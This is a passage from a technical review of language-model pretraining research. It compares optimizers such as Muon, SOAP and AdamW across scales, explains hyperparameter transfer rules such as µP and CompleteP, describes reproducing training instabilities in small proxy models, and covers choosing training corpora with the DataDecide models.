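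The two studies' results for SOAP also conflict. Its speedup grew with longer training in Wen's experiments, but AdamW overtook it in long runs of Semenov's largest models. Semenov's team usually tuned near a Chinchilla ratio of 1 and reused those settings for longer training. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for a ratio of about 7, SOAP and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix, so settings tuned for shorter training probably account for some of SOAP's decline.

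Semenov's results are encouraging for the use of small proxies that keep the batch size fixed. The ranking of optimizers hardly changed between 124 and 210 million parameters, or between an ordinary Transformer and a mixture-of-experts model based on it. But Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of an averaged gradient, looked competitive with AdamW in small models with large batches and fell well behind it at 720 million parameters.

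Small batches can also make a matrix optimizer look slower than it would be with larger ones. Muon's extra arithmetic depends on the size of the matrices, not on the number of tokens in the batch, so it takes up a larger share of the training time when batches are small. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 18 and 34 million parameters on batches of only 4,096 tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the same amount of data. But its optimizer steps took up more than half of the training time, compared with 9 percent for AdamW, and AdamW had the lower loss after the same training time.

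The extra time that new optimizers take per step, relative to AdamW, is usually smaller in larger runs, but it is not always negligible. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), a step at 760 million parameters took 15 percent longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 2.3 times as long with SOAP. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image generators of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss at a given step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

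### Is the shrinking advantage real?

Three months after Wen's study, Qiu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that the advantage shrinks only when developers choose the wrong settings for larger models.

Their argument depends on $\eta\lambda$, the fraction by which weight decay shrinks a weight at each step. They found that the best fraction falls in proportion to 1/width for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW, developers usually lower the learning rate $\eta$ in proportion to 1/width, so they can leave $\lambda$ fixed. According to µP, a theory for keeping training behaviour stable across widths, Muon's learning rate for the hidden matrices should stay constant as the width grows, so developers have to lower $\lambda$ instead. If they leave it fixed, they apply too much weight decay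 to the wide models.

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used these rules to set the hyperparameters for models up to 1.4 billion. They copied the widths and depths from Wen's study and trained every model at a Chinchilla ratio of 1. At every size, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon, SOAP or Shampoo (the optimizer SOAP is based on). When they left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled both by 1/width, which suits AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

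That last figure resembles Wen's result, but Wen's team did not make the same mistake. They retuned Muon's learning rate at each size up to 520 million parameters but kept its weight decay fixed, because one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every setting. That tolerance is generous, since at 520 million parameters and a ratio of 8, AdamW would need roughly 13 percent more tokens to lower its loss by 0.0064, which is more than Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen's team used a full search to check the extrapolated settings only for AdamW, so the settings for Muon may have been worse.

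Qiu's evidence has a similar gap, because the team tuned AdamW thoroughly only on the smallest model. Slightly poor tuning of AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters would make the other optimizers' advantage look steadier than it is. A large error is unlikely, since doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay in the larger models gave no improvement for any optimizer. But even a small error would matter. Qiu and colleagues calculate that when loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in compute. They also used batches of only 0.12 million tokens and never trained beyond a ratio of 1, so they did not test the long runs in which Wen's team had measured the 1.1.

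In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) also concluded that weight decay was responsible. They argue that in a network with normalization layers, the size of a weight matrix hardly affects the output, and that what matters is how fast the matrix changes direction, which weight decay controls indirectly through the matrix's size. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of every matrix and every update, so the learning rate sets that speed directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10 percent faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster, and its lead grew with longer training.

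Some of that gain comes from Hyperball, not Muon. On a public benchmark that measures the steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28, Hyperball cut AdamW's steps from 5,625 to 4,875, while Muon needed 3,325 with or without it. A fair test of whether Muon's own advantage lasts would use Hyperball with both optimizers.

### Evidence from larger models

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) frames the dispute as whether Muon changes only the constant in the scaling law, which would keep its compute saving the same at every size, or also the exponent. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents for AdamW and Muon, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. Its fit uses only total compute. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticizes this approach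 because it merges the effects of model size and data. Such a fit could hide an advantage that shrinks with model size and grows with data, the pattern Wen's team had found.

The largest controlled comparison comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Transformer with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP had lower losses than AdamW. At the same batch size, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored 58.2 on a hard version of MMLU and 82.5 on mathematics, compared with 54.5 and 79.7 when trained with AdamW, but the two tied on coding.

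These results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage disappears soon after 1.2 billion parameters, at least with very large batches. NVIDIA's standard batch was 25 million tokens, about 60 times the smallest in Wen's study, and Muon's lead over AdamW widened as batches grew. NVIDIA also matched the size of the optimizers' updates instead of tuning each learning rate separately, and Qiu and colleagues consider that matching rule wrong for Muon. The comparison therefore doesn't give a reliable speedup to compare with 1.1 or 1.4.

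NVIDIA's experiments also exposed a fault in SOAP that would have looked harmless in a small proxy. To save time, the standard version updates its rotation only every few steps and leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model oscillate, but the model recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient solved the problem.

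*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon or a variant of it. Their developers evidently thought Muon worthwhile, but nobody has published an otherwise identical AdamW-trained version of any of these models to measure the gain.

A test at about 7 billion parameters could settle the dispute. Wen's team fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon in the first study. At that size and a Chinchilla ratio of 1, the laws predict a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, a difference smaller than the typical error of either fit. If Qiu's team is right that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, Muon's loss should be about 0.026 lower. Wen's laws also give Muon a higher irreducible loss than AdamW, 1.81 against 1.73, although both optimizers trained on the same text. Small runs determine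 this number poorly, as in the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm. A fair test would require tuning the learning rate and weight decay of both optimizers at a billion parameters or more, and using the same batch size and a complete learning-rate decay for both.

The nearest existing result is an 8-billion-parameter comparison in Wen and colleagues' Hyperball study, at a ratio of about 1. Muon with Hyperball finished 0.04 below AdamW, much better than the first study's scaling laws would suggest. However, the team chose both runs' settings by hand, and only Muon used Hyperball.

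## Carrying learning rates and stability findings from small networks to large ones

A learning rate tuned on a small network is usually too high for a large one, so developers need a rule for converting it. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network did very badly when trained at the narrowest network's best rate.

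### Why wide networks need smaller steps

In a network of width $n$, each hidden unit multiplies $n$ incoming numbers by $n$ weights and adds up the products. Before training, the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the typical size of their sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. A training step changes the weights in a way that depends on the inputs, so the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction and their combined effect grows as $n$.

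Because AdamW and its predecessor Adam rescale the gradient, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the rate is 0.01. At width 256, one step can change a unit's output by up to 256 × 0.01 = 2.56. At width 4,096, the same rate can change it by up to 41. To bring the change back to 2.56, the developer has to divide the rate by 16, to 0.000625.

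Dividing the rate by 16 in every layer would cause a different problem, because the embedding table involves no sum over the width and its entries would learn 16 times more slowly. A single rate for the whole network has to compromise between the two problems. In *Tensor Programs V*, a Transformer of width 8,192 with one well-tuned rate did worse than one of the same width with rates scaled separately for each layer.

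### The rules for width

A parametrization is a set of rules for changing the initial weights, learning rates and multipliers as a network grows. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, is derived by requiring that the numbers inside the network keep the same typical size at every width and that every layer learn as fast as that allows. For Adam, the rules follow from the sums above. Let $m$ be the target's width divided by the proxy's.

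If the initial hidden weights have variance $\sigma^2$ and the inputs have size 1, the sum of $n$ products of weights and inputs has variance $n\sigma^2$. Keeping this variance at 1 requires $\sigma^2 = 1/n$, which standard networks already use. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ can change the sum by up to $n\eta$, so the hidden learning rate has to fall as $1/n$ to keep this change from growing with $n$.

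For each token in the vocabulary, the last layer also sums $n$ products. Training aligns the layer's weights with its inputs, so these sums would grow in proportion to $n$. A simple fix is to multiply the output by $1/m$ and leave the layer's initial variance and learning rate unchanged. One step then changes the output by up to $n\eta/m$, which is the same at every width.

| Setting | Rule | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
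|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial hidden weights | $1/n$ | 1/256 | 1/4,096 |
| Learning rate of hidden layers | divide by $m$ | 0.01 | 0.000625 |
| Multiplier on the output | $1/m$ | 1 | 1/16 |
| Learning rate of embeddings and last layer | unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Attention needs a similar correction. To compare two tokens, it takes a list of numbers computed from one, the query, and a list computed from the other, the key, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds the products. Standard Transformers divide this sum by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of each list. µP divides by $d$ because queries and keys become correlated during training.

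These arguments concern very wide networks, and a formal proof of transfer came late. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first proof of transfer across width, but that proof covers only linear networks. It is also odd that narrow proxies work. The proxy must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, yet its loss must still be far from the large network's for the large network to be worth training. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best rate at width 128 was already nearly optimal for wider networks. The paper's explanation is that a few components of the loss determine the best rate and hardly change with width, while the rest of the loss depends little on the rate.

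### The first transfer experiments

*Tensor Programs V* tested µP on a translation model with 40 million parameters. The team compared 5 tuning trials on the full-size model with 64 trials on a proxy a quarter as wide, using equal compute, and repeated each search 25 times. The proxy search reached a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while direct tuning reached 35.00. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. When the team copied the proxy's settings without µP, training diverged.

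A proxy with 13 million parameters also supplied the settings for BERT-large, a text encoder with 350 million. These settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe, and the whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Its proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, and tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the full run. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The difference may not come entirely from the settings, because the rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding token positions, and it used 16-bit arithmetic while the µP model needed 32-bit to avoid frequent divergence. Nobody tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model directly, so the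 test also gives little evidence of how close the transferred settings were to the best ones.

The team found that transfer generally worked if the proxy was at least about 256 units wide and 4 layers deep, and was trained for at least 5,000 steps. They did not expect it to work for settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, because the best values for these settings depend on the data as well as the model.

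### Depth

Width rules control how much each layer changes in one step, but a deeper network has more layers making changes. In a Transformer, each block adds its result to a running total. If 128 layers all push that total in the same direction, it moves 64 times as far as with 2 layers. Depth rules therefore shrink each block's contribution:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

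Here $h_\ell$ is the running total, $F_\ell$ is the block's computation and $L$ is the number of layers. Researchers have mostly considered $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. To go from 2 layers to 128 with $\alpha = 0.5$, the developer divides both the multiplier and the hidden learning rate by 8. With $\alpha = 1$, the developer divides the multiplier by 64 and leaves the learning rate unchanged. In both cases the combined reduction is 64-fold, which offsets the 64-fold increase in layers.

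Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't be lazy* that the two options still differ in what the layers learn. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each layer's weights change so little in a very deep network that the layer is almost a linear function of them, which wastes much of the depth. The team calls this lazy learning. Their parametrization, CompleteP, uses $\alpha = 1$ and adds rules for the learning rates of normalization layers and biases, for weight decay, and for AdamW's constant $\epsilon$.

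The team trained networks of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and the best initial variance changed with depth under the standard rules, under µP and with $\alpha = 0.5$, but stayed the same under CompleteP. They then trained models at 20 tokens per parameter, with batch sizes and weight decay suited to each run. The choice of learning rate mattered much less in these runs, though CompleteP still had the lowest losses. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP used 11.8 percent less compute than µP when each method had its best network shape, and 34.4 percent less in a network of 179 layers.

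Depth rules also affect comparisons of architectures. Kaplan's team found that the best networks were about 100 times as wide as deep, and many developers adopted that ratio. But the rules Kaplan's team used gave deep networks unsuitable settings. Dey and colleagues found that with CompleteP, even networks with a ratio of about 10 came close to the best loss.

Researchers still disagree about $\alpha$. Yang and others argued in 2024 that no value allows true transfer across depth and that 0.5 works best in practice. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best learning rate transferred with both 0.5 and 1, and that 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model tested. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found an error in CompleteP's rule for $\epsilon$ in the embedding layer, and that Dey's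 published code used one $\epsilon$ for all weights. Dey's team has since corrected both. It is unclear whether those mistakes caused the failure at 0.5, but a small error in the rules can evidently look like a failure of transfer.

New architectures can also need new rules. nGPT, for example, is a Transformer that keeps its weights and internal vectors at a fixed length. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), its best learning rate does not transfer from small networks to large ones unless developers change its parametrization.

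### Weight decay

µP's rule for hidden layers depends on an assumption: updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, and the difference grows with width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured both alignments in language models modelled on Meta's LLaMA. The assumption held only briefly. Soon after training began, updates and weights were about equally aligned with the inputs, at every width.

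Batch size is part of the reason. Each batch had about a million tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. When the batch is that much larger than the width, a token's output changes mainly because of the other tokens in the batch, whose gradients are less well aligned with its input.

Once the alignments are equal, networks of different widths need the same relative update, which is the size of a step divided by the size of the weights. Weight decay controls this fraction. AdamW's updates make the weights grow and decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. From then on, the relative update is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. If a developer makes a network 16 times as wide, divides $\eta$ by 16 and leaves $\lambda$ alone, the relative update falls to a quarter of its previous size and the wide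 network learns too slowly. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 16 restores the relative update. In models of up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well with this correction and poorly without it.

The lower rate in µP then matters mainly at the start, where it works like an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues could often get the same benefit without µP by adding a warmup in which the rate rises exponentially, though this sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high rates. A linear warmup did not work as well, even when it lasted half the run.

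This seems to conflict with the optimizer study by Qiu and colleagues, who found that the best $\eta\lambda$ falls in proportion to 1/width. Training length may explain some of the difference, since Qiu's wider models also trained on more tokens. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose that, with other things equal, both settings should follow

$$\eta \propto \sqrt{B/D} \qquad\qquad \lambda \propto \sqrt{B/D}$$

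where $B$ is the batch size and $D$ the number of training tokens. If the batch size stays fixed, $\eta\lambda$ then falls as the data grow, which at least agrees with Qiu's result in direction.

### Batch size and training length

Under the same formula, a run with four times the data needs half the learning rate if the batch size stays the same, and no change if the batch size also quadruples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues confirmed this in experiments but expect it to break down for very large batches. Their experiments used only one learning-rate schedule, and the best shape for a schedule can also depend on the length of the run. A test of 4,842 schedules on a model with 121 million parameters compared the best schedules for five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

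The best learning rate from a proxy with 58 million parameters gave a slightly higher loss than necessary when used to train a model with 483 million. With a proxy of 136 million parameters, there was almost no increase in loss.

These rules made it practical for the team to tune far more settings than usual. In a 50-million-parameter model, they searched for separate values of the learning rate, weight decay and other settings for each type of module, 79 settings in all. The best model with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. At 1.3 billion parameters and 420 times the compute, the transferred settings gave a speedup of only 27 percent. The team does not know whether the benefit itself shrinks with scale or the transfer is imperfect.

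### Fitted laws for the learning rate

Instead of deriving the rate from theory, developers can measure the best rate in several small runs and fit a power law to the results. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, obtained

$$\eta^{*} = 38.46\,N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35}$$

from mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. By this law, ten times the parameters lower the best rate by 40 percent, and ten times the data lower it by 55 percent. The formula from Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives a larger cut of 68 percent for ten times the data. The effect of size is also gentler than in µP. Zhou's models grew in width and depth together, so their parameters grew roughly as the cube of the width, and the fitted rate fell roughly as width to the power −0.67 instead of −1.

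The team then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the learning rate from the fitted law and once with settings transferred from a 2-billion-parameter proxy by an extended version of µP. The models trained with the fitted law's rate did better at both sizes. After a final phase of learning-rate decay, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with that rate scored 43.5 on MMLU and 42.8 on a Chinese equivalent, compared with 42.2 and 40.6 for the one trained with the transferred settings.

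Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures have removed much of the problem that µP was meant to solve. Their models use QK-norm, which normalizes queries and keys before comparing them. Even without µP, the values inside these models did not blow up as width increased. When the team removed QK-norm, attention values blew up as *Tensor Programs V* had described.

This is good evidence for fitting a law when a developer has enough compute to do so, but weaker evidence against µP. The largest model in the fit had 3 billion parameters, so reaching 4 billion required little extrapolation in size. The µP settings also relied on extra rules for experts, weight decay and training length, and any of these could have caused the loss in quality.

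Power laws fitted to small runs can also mispredict the best learning rate for larger ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the best learning rate followed a straight line over short ranges but bent upward at larger scales, so extrapolating from small runs gave a rate that was too low.

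Their explanation again involves weight decay. The best learning rate is lower in long runs, and at a low rate the weights take longer to reach the balance between growth and decay. A somewhat higher rate gets them there sooner. When the team replaced the learning rate with the effective learning rate, which measures how much each step changes the weights' direction, the line became much straighter.

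The table shows the result of predicting the learning rate for a model with 707 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The prediction came from runs that used about 21 percent of the compute of a full search at that scale. Extra compute is how much longer the model would have to train to make up for the wrong rate.

| Smaller runs used | Quantity extrapolated | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
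| Full-size model, less data | Learning rate | 8.7% |
| Full-size model, less data | Effective learning rate | 1.3% |
| Smaller models, all the data | Learning rate | 7.9% |
| Smaller models, all the data | Effective learning rate | 2.2% |

Yang and colleagues recommend shortening the run rather than shrinking the model. In these figures, though, the choice of quantity matters far more than the choice of proxy. With a search budget of 13 percent, extrapolating the ordinary rate meant 17 percent extra compute, although the loss was only 0.0066 above the best.

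Zhou and colleagues gave four groups of layers separate learning rates and concluded that this brought no significant gain, because the losses stayed within 0.01 of each other. But reducing loss by 0.01 can take a lot of extra compute, so their result does not rule out the gains that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Teams have reported training failures in large Transformers that did not occur in small ones with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that small models can fail in the same ways at higher learning rates. They trained models with 2.4 million to 4.8 billion parameters, usually for 100,000 steps.

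One of these failures starts in attention. The products of queries and keys, called attention logits, pass through a softmax, which turns them into attention weights that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logits grow tenfold, to 20, 10 and 0, the first token gets 0.99995 and attention can hardly learn to use the others. Attention logits are especially likely to grow because the query and the key both depend on learned weights, so doubling those weights quadruples the logits but only doubles the output of most layers.

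Dehghani and colleagues used QK-norm to stop training from diverging in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman's team found that small models without QK-norm also diverged at high learning rates, and that the highest usable rate fell as models grew. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

The other failure affects the output logits, the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. The probability of token $i$ is $e^{y_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{y_j}$ over the vocabulary. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop the logits from all drifting in the same direction. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative towards the end of training and the loss diverged. *Output Embedding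 Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), which tests remedies on the same kind of small proxy, traces the failure to rounding errors that the exponentials amplify. Z-loss, the remedy used in large models, also worked in the small ones. It adds 0.0001 × $(\log Z)^2$ to the loss, which keeps $Z$ near 1.

To compare remedies, Wortsman and colleagues defined learning-rate sensitivity as

$$\text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \big[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0) - \ell^{*}\big]$$

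where $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ is the loss before training and $\ell^{*}$ is the best final loss. They used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Suppose that the final losses are 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 4.0 and 12, and that the loss before training is 10.4. The differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 7.4, and the sensitivity is 1.29, most of it from the one run that diverged.

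Sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size, with or without QK-norm, and rose faster with depth than with width. This measure includes learning rates far from the best one, so it can rise even if good settings are easier to find by chance in larger models, as Lourie and colleagues found. µP kept the best learning rate stable across widths but did not lower the loss or the sensitivity, and models still needed QK-norm at high learning rates.

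### Forecasting a failure

Wortsman's team also tried to predict a failure in a model they had not yet trained. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. The team measured this logit after 2,000 steps in models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the results. Extrapolating the curve, they predicted that the logit would cross the threshold in a model with 4.8 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-norm. They trained that model, and it diverged. This was a single forecast, but the fit also came close to the logit's actual value.

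A similar trend across model sizes revealed a problem with the constant $\epsilon$ in AdamW's denominator that no small run showed on its own. Gradients got smaller as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest models they approached the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. When a gradient's typical size equals $\epsilon$, the update is only half as large as it should be. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

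*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) later tested attention logits as a warning sign in models with 540 million parameters. At high learning rates, some runs diverged once the largest logit passed 4,000, a lower threshold than in Wortsman's experiments. Runs that diverged because of noisy training data had much smaller logits. A developer who watches only for large logits could therefore miss a failure caused by the data.

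### Loss spikes and late failures

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but not fast loss spikes, in which the loss jumps and often recovers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how a spike can arise in a model with two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. The loss is zero along a curved valley where $w_1w_2 = 1$, and the curvature across the valley is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Plain gradient descent overshoots by more at each step if the learning rate times this curvature exceeds 2. The learning rate must therefore stay below 1 at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, but below about 0.22 at $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1/3$. A rate of 0.5 works at the first point and causes a spike at the second. Researchers do not yet know whether spikes in large language models have this cause.

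Shallow proxies can fail to show the loss spikes that occur in deeper networks. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that in MIST, a family of chemistry models, spikes did not occur in models with fewer than 10 layers and seemed to become more likely with depth. The loss did not recover after a spike unless the developers intervened.

Short proxy runs can miss failures too, even when the proxy is vulnerable to them. *MSign* (2026) describes training collapses in four models. Those with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters failed after about 2,000 and 3,000 steps. Those with 5 million and 40 million parameters failed only after about 30,000 and 50,000 steps, so they would have seemed stable in a 20,000-step run. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) attributes some late failures to low-precision arithmetic, in which rounding errors combine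 with slowly growing output logits. These "time-bomb" spikes appeared only after prolonged training, but they occurred even in architectures that largely suppress faster spikes.

Large training runs can keep spiking long after the early phase that a short proxy run covers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, counts the spikes over each model's whole training history. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 52 percent of spikes occurred in the first 40 percent of training, compared with the vast majority in K2-V2, an earlier model with a similar architecture.

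## Choosing among 25 training corpora with small language models

Loss works less well for comparing training corpora than for comparing optimizers, where every candidate trains on the same text. A model trained mostly on encyclopedia articles predicts encyclopedia articles well even if it does poorly at other tasks, so the ranking of corpora depends on which held-out text the researchers pick. Developers therefore often compare corpora by benchmark scores, even though these are noisier than loss and small models often score no better than chance.

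Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to test how well results from small models predict which training corpora will work better for larger ones. They trained language models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

### The corpora and the target ranking

Some of the corpora are well-known collections, such as C4, Dolma, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, all taken largely or entirely from the web. The others are variants of such collections: Dolma without its code or its Reddit posts, DCLM-Baseline reduced to the pages that an automatic quality filter rates highest, or mixtures of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. Some corpora are very similar; two, for example, differ only in the minimum score that one filter required.

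Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. Developers often train for this long because a small model with extra training is cheaper to use than a large one. The billion-parameter target models trained on 100 billion tokens. A 150-million-parameter model trained on 15 billion, which took just under 2 percent of the compute used for a target model.

The team tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge and everyday situations. For each question, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave to the text of each answer, rather than having it choose a letter, and adjusted for the answer's length. The model got a question right if the correct answer had the highest adjusted probability. A corpus's score is the average accuracy on the ten benchmarks.

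The target ranking averages three full billion-parameter runs per corpus, because a benchmark score can vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise, a corpus that is truly 1 point better than another on a benchmark scores higher only 64 percent of the time with one run each, and 73 percent with three. Even a perfect proxy would then appear to be wrong about more than a quarter of such pairs, because the target ranking would be wrong. Averaging over benchmarks helps more. If the better corpus leads by 1 point on all ten benchmarks and their noise is independent, its average over three runs is higher 97 percent of the time.

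Many of the corpora are closer than that. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates that the average scores of the 25 corpora span 7.6 points, so neighbours in the ranking are about 0.3 points apart on average. With gaps this small, part of the target order is probably due to luck.

### One small size against a fitted curve

Ranking the corpora by the benchmark scores of models with 150 million parameters orders about 80 percent of pairs correctly, or roughly 240 of the 300 possible pairs. This share, called decision accuracy, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used for the proxy. Viola finds that no model size smaller than the target exceeds 89 percent, even though the largest of these uses more than 40 percent of the target's compute.

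A large model stopped partway through training predicted the ranking as well as a smaller model trained to completion with the same compute. All the DataDecide models of a given size share an optimizer and a learning-rate schedule, so the final decay probably helps every corpus by a similar amount. In the optimizer experiments, by contrast, loss curves crossed as the learning rate fell.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried extrapolating from several sizes. Their basic version uses two formulas:

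$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

The first curve predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the compute $C$. The second turns this loss into accuracy, and is S-shaped because accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and then levels off. The team fitted both curves separately for each corpus, then ranked the corpora by their predicted accuracy at the target model's compute.

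They tested eight versions of this method. Some left out the irreducible loss $E$, some ignored the first half of training when fitting the second curve, and some predicted accuracy from compute in one step. None clearly beat ranking at a single size for the same compute, and the best only matched it.

The forecasts were not accurate enough to distinguish corpora this similar. When the team fitted the curves to all 13 smaller sizes, which together need 79 percent as much compute as the target, the basic version was wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average and the best version by 2.6. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens was wrong by 65 points, because every finished run used 100 tokens per parameter and the effects of the two terms could hardly be distinguished.

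These errors can change the ranking because each corpus gets its own curve, and extrapolation magnifies the noise in that corpus's scores. For example, a straight line through the scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ at two model sizes forecasts a score of $2y_2 - y_1$ at a third, larger size, if the three sizes are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the forecast's noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.2\,\sigma$.

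Now suppose that one corpus is truly 1 point better than another at all three sizes, and that $\sigma$ is 0.5 points. Ranking the two corpora by $y_2$ alone picks the wrong one 8 percent of the time. Ranking them by the extrapolated line picks the wrong one 26 percent of the time, and it takes more compute because the developer has to train models at both sizes. Extrapolating would be worth the extra noise only if corpora often switched order between the second size and the third. The basic version of extrapolation in DataDecide is even more flexible than a straight line, with seven fitted constants for every combination of corpus and benchmark.

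The team takes the 80 percent as a sign that corpora overtake one another relatively rarely between the small size and the target, but also reports that the measured trends cross often. Both can be true if most crossings are between corpora with nearly equal scores, where noise alone can change the order. The eight methods were simple baselines, and a method that fitted all the corpora together, with some shared constants, would have fewer numbers to estimate and might do better.

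### Why some benchmarks are easier to predict

The 80 percent figure is for the average of ten benchmarks, and the proxies' accuracy varied widely among them. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxies ranked the corpora well with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, small proxies were of little use below a certain amount of compute but improved steadily above it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the only proxies that ranked the corpora better than chance were partly trained models of the full target size.

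Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the DataDecide models to study what makes a benchmark predictable. They defined signal as the gap in scores between the best and worst corpus, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), with both divided by the average score. Using checkpoints takes less compute than repeating the training run. The team also trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and found that benchmarks with noisier checkpoints varied more between runs.

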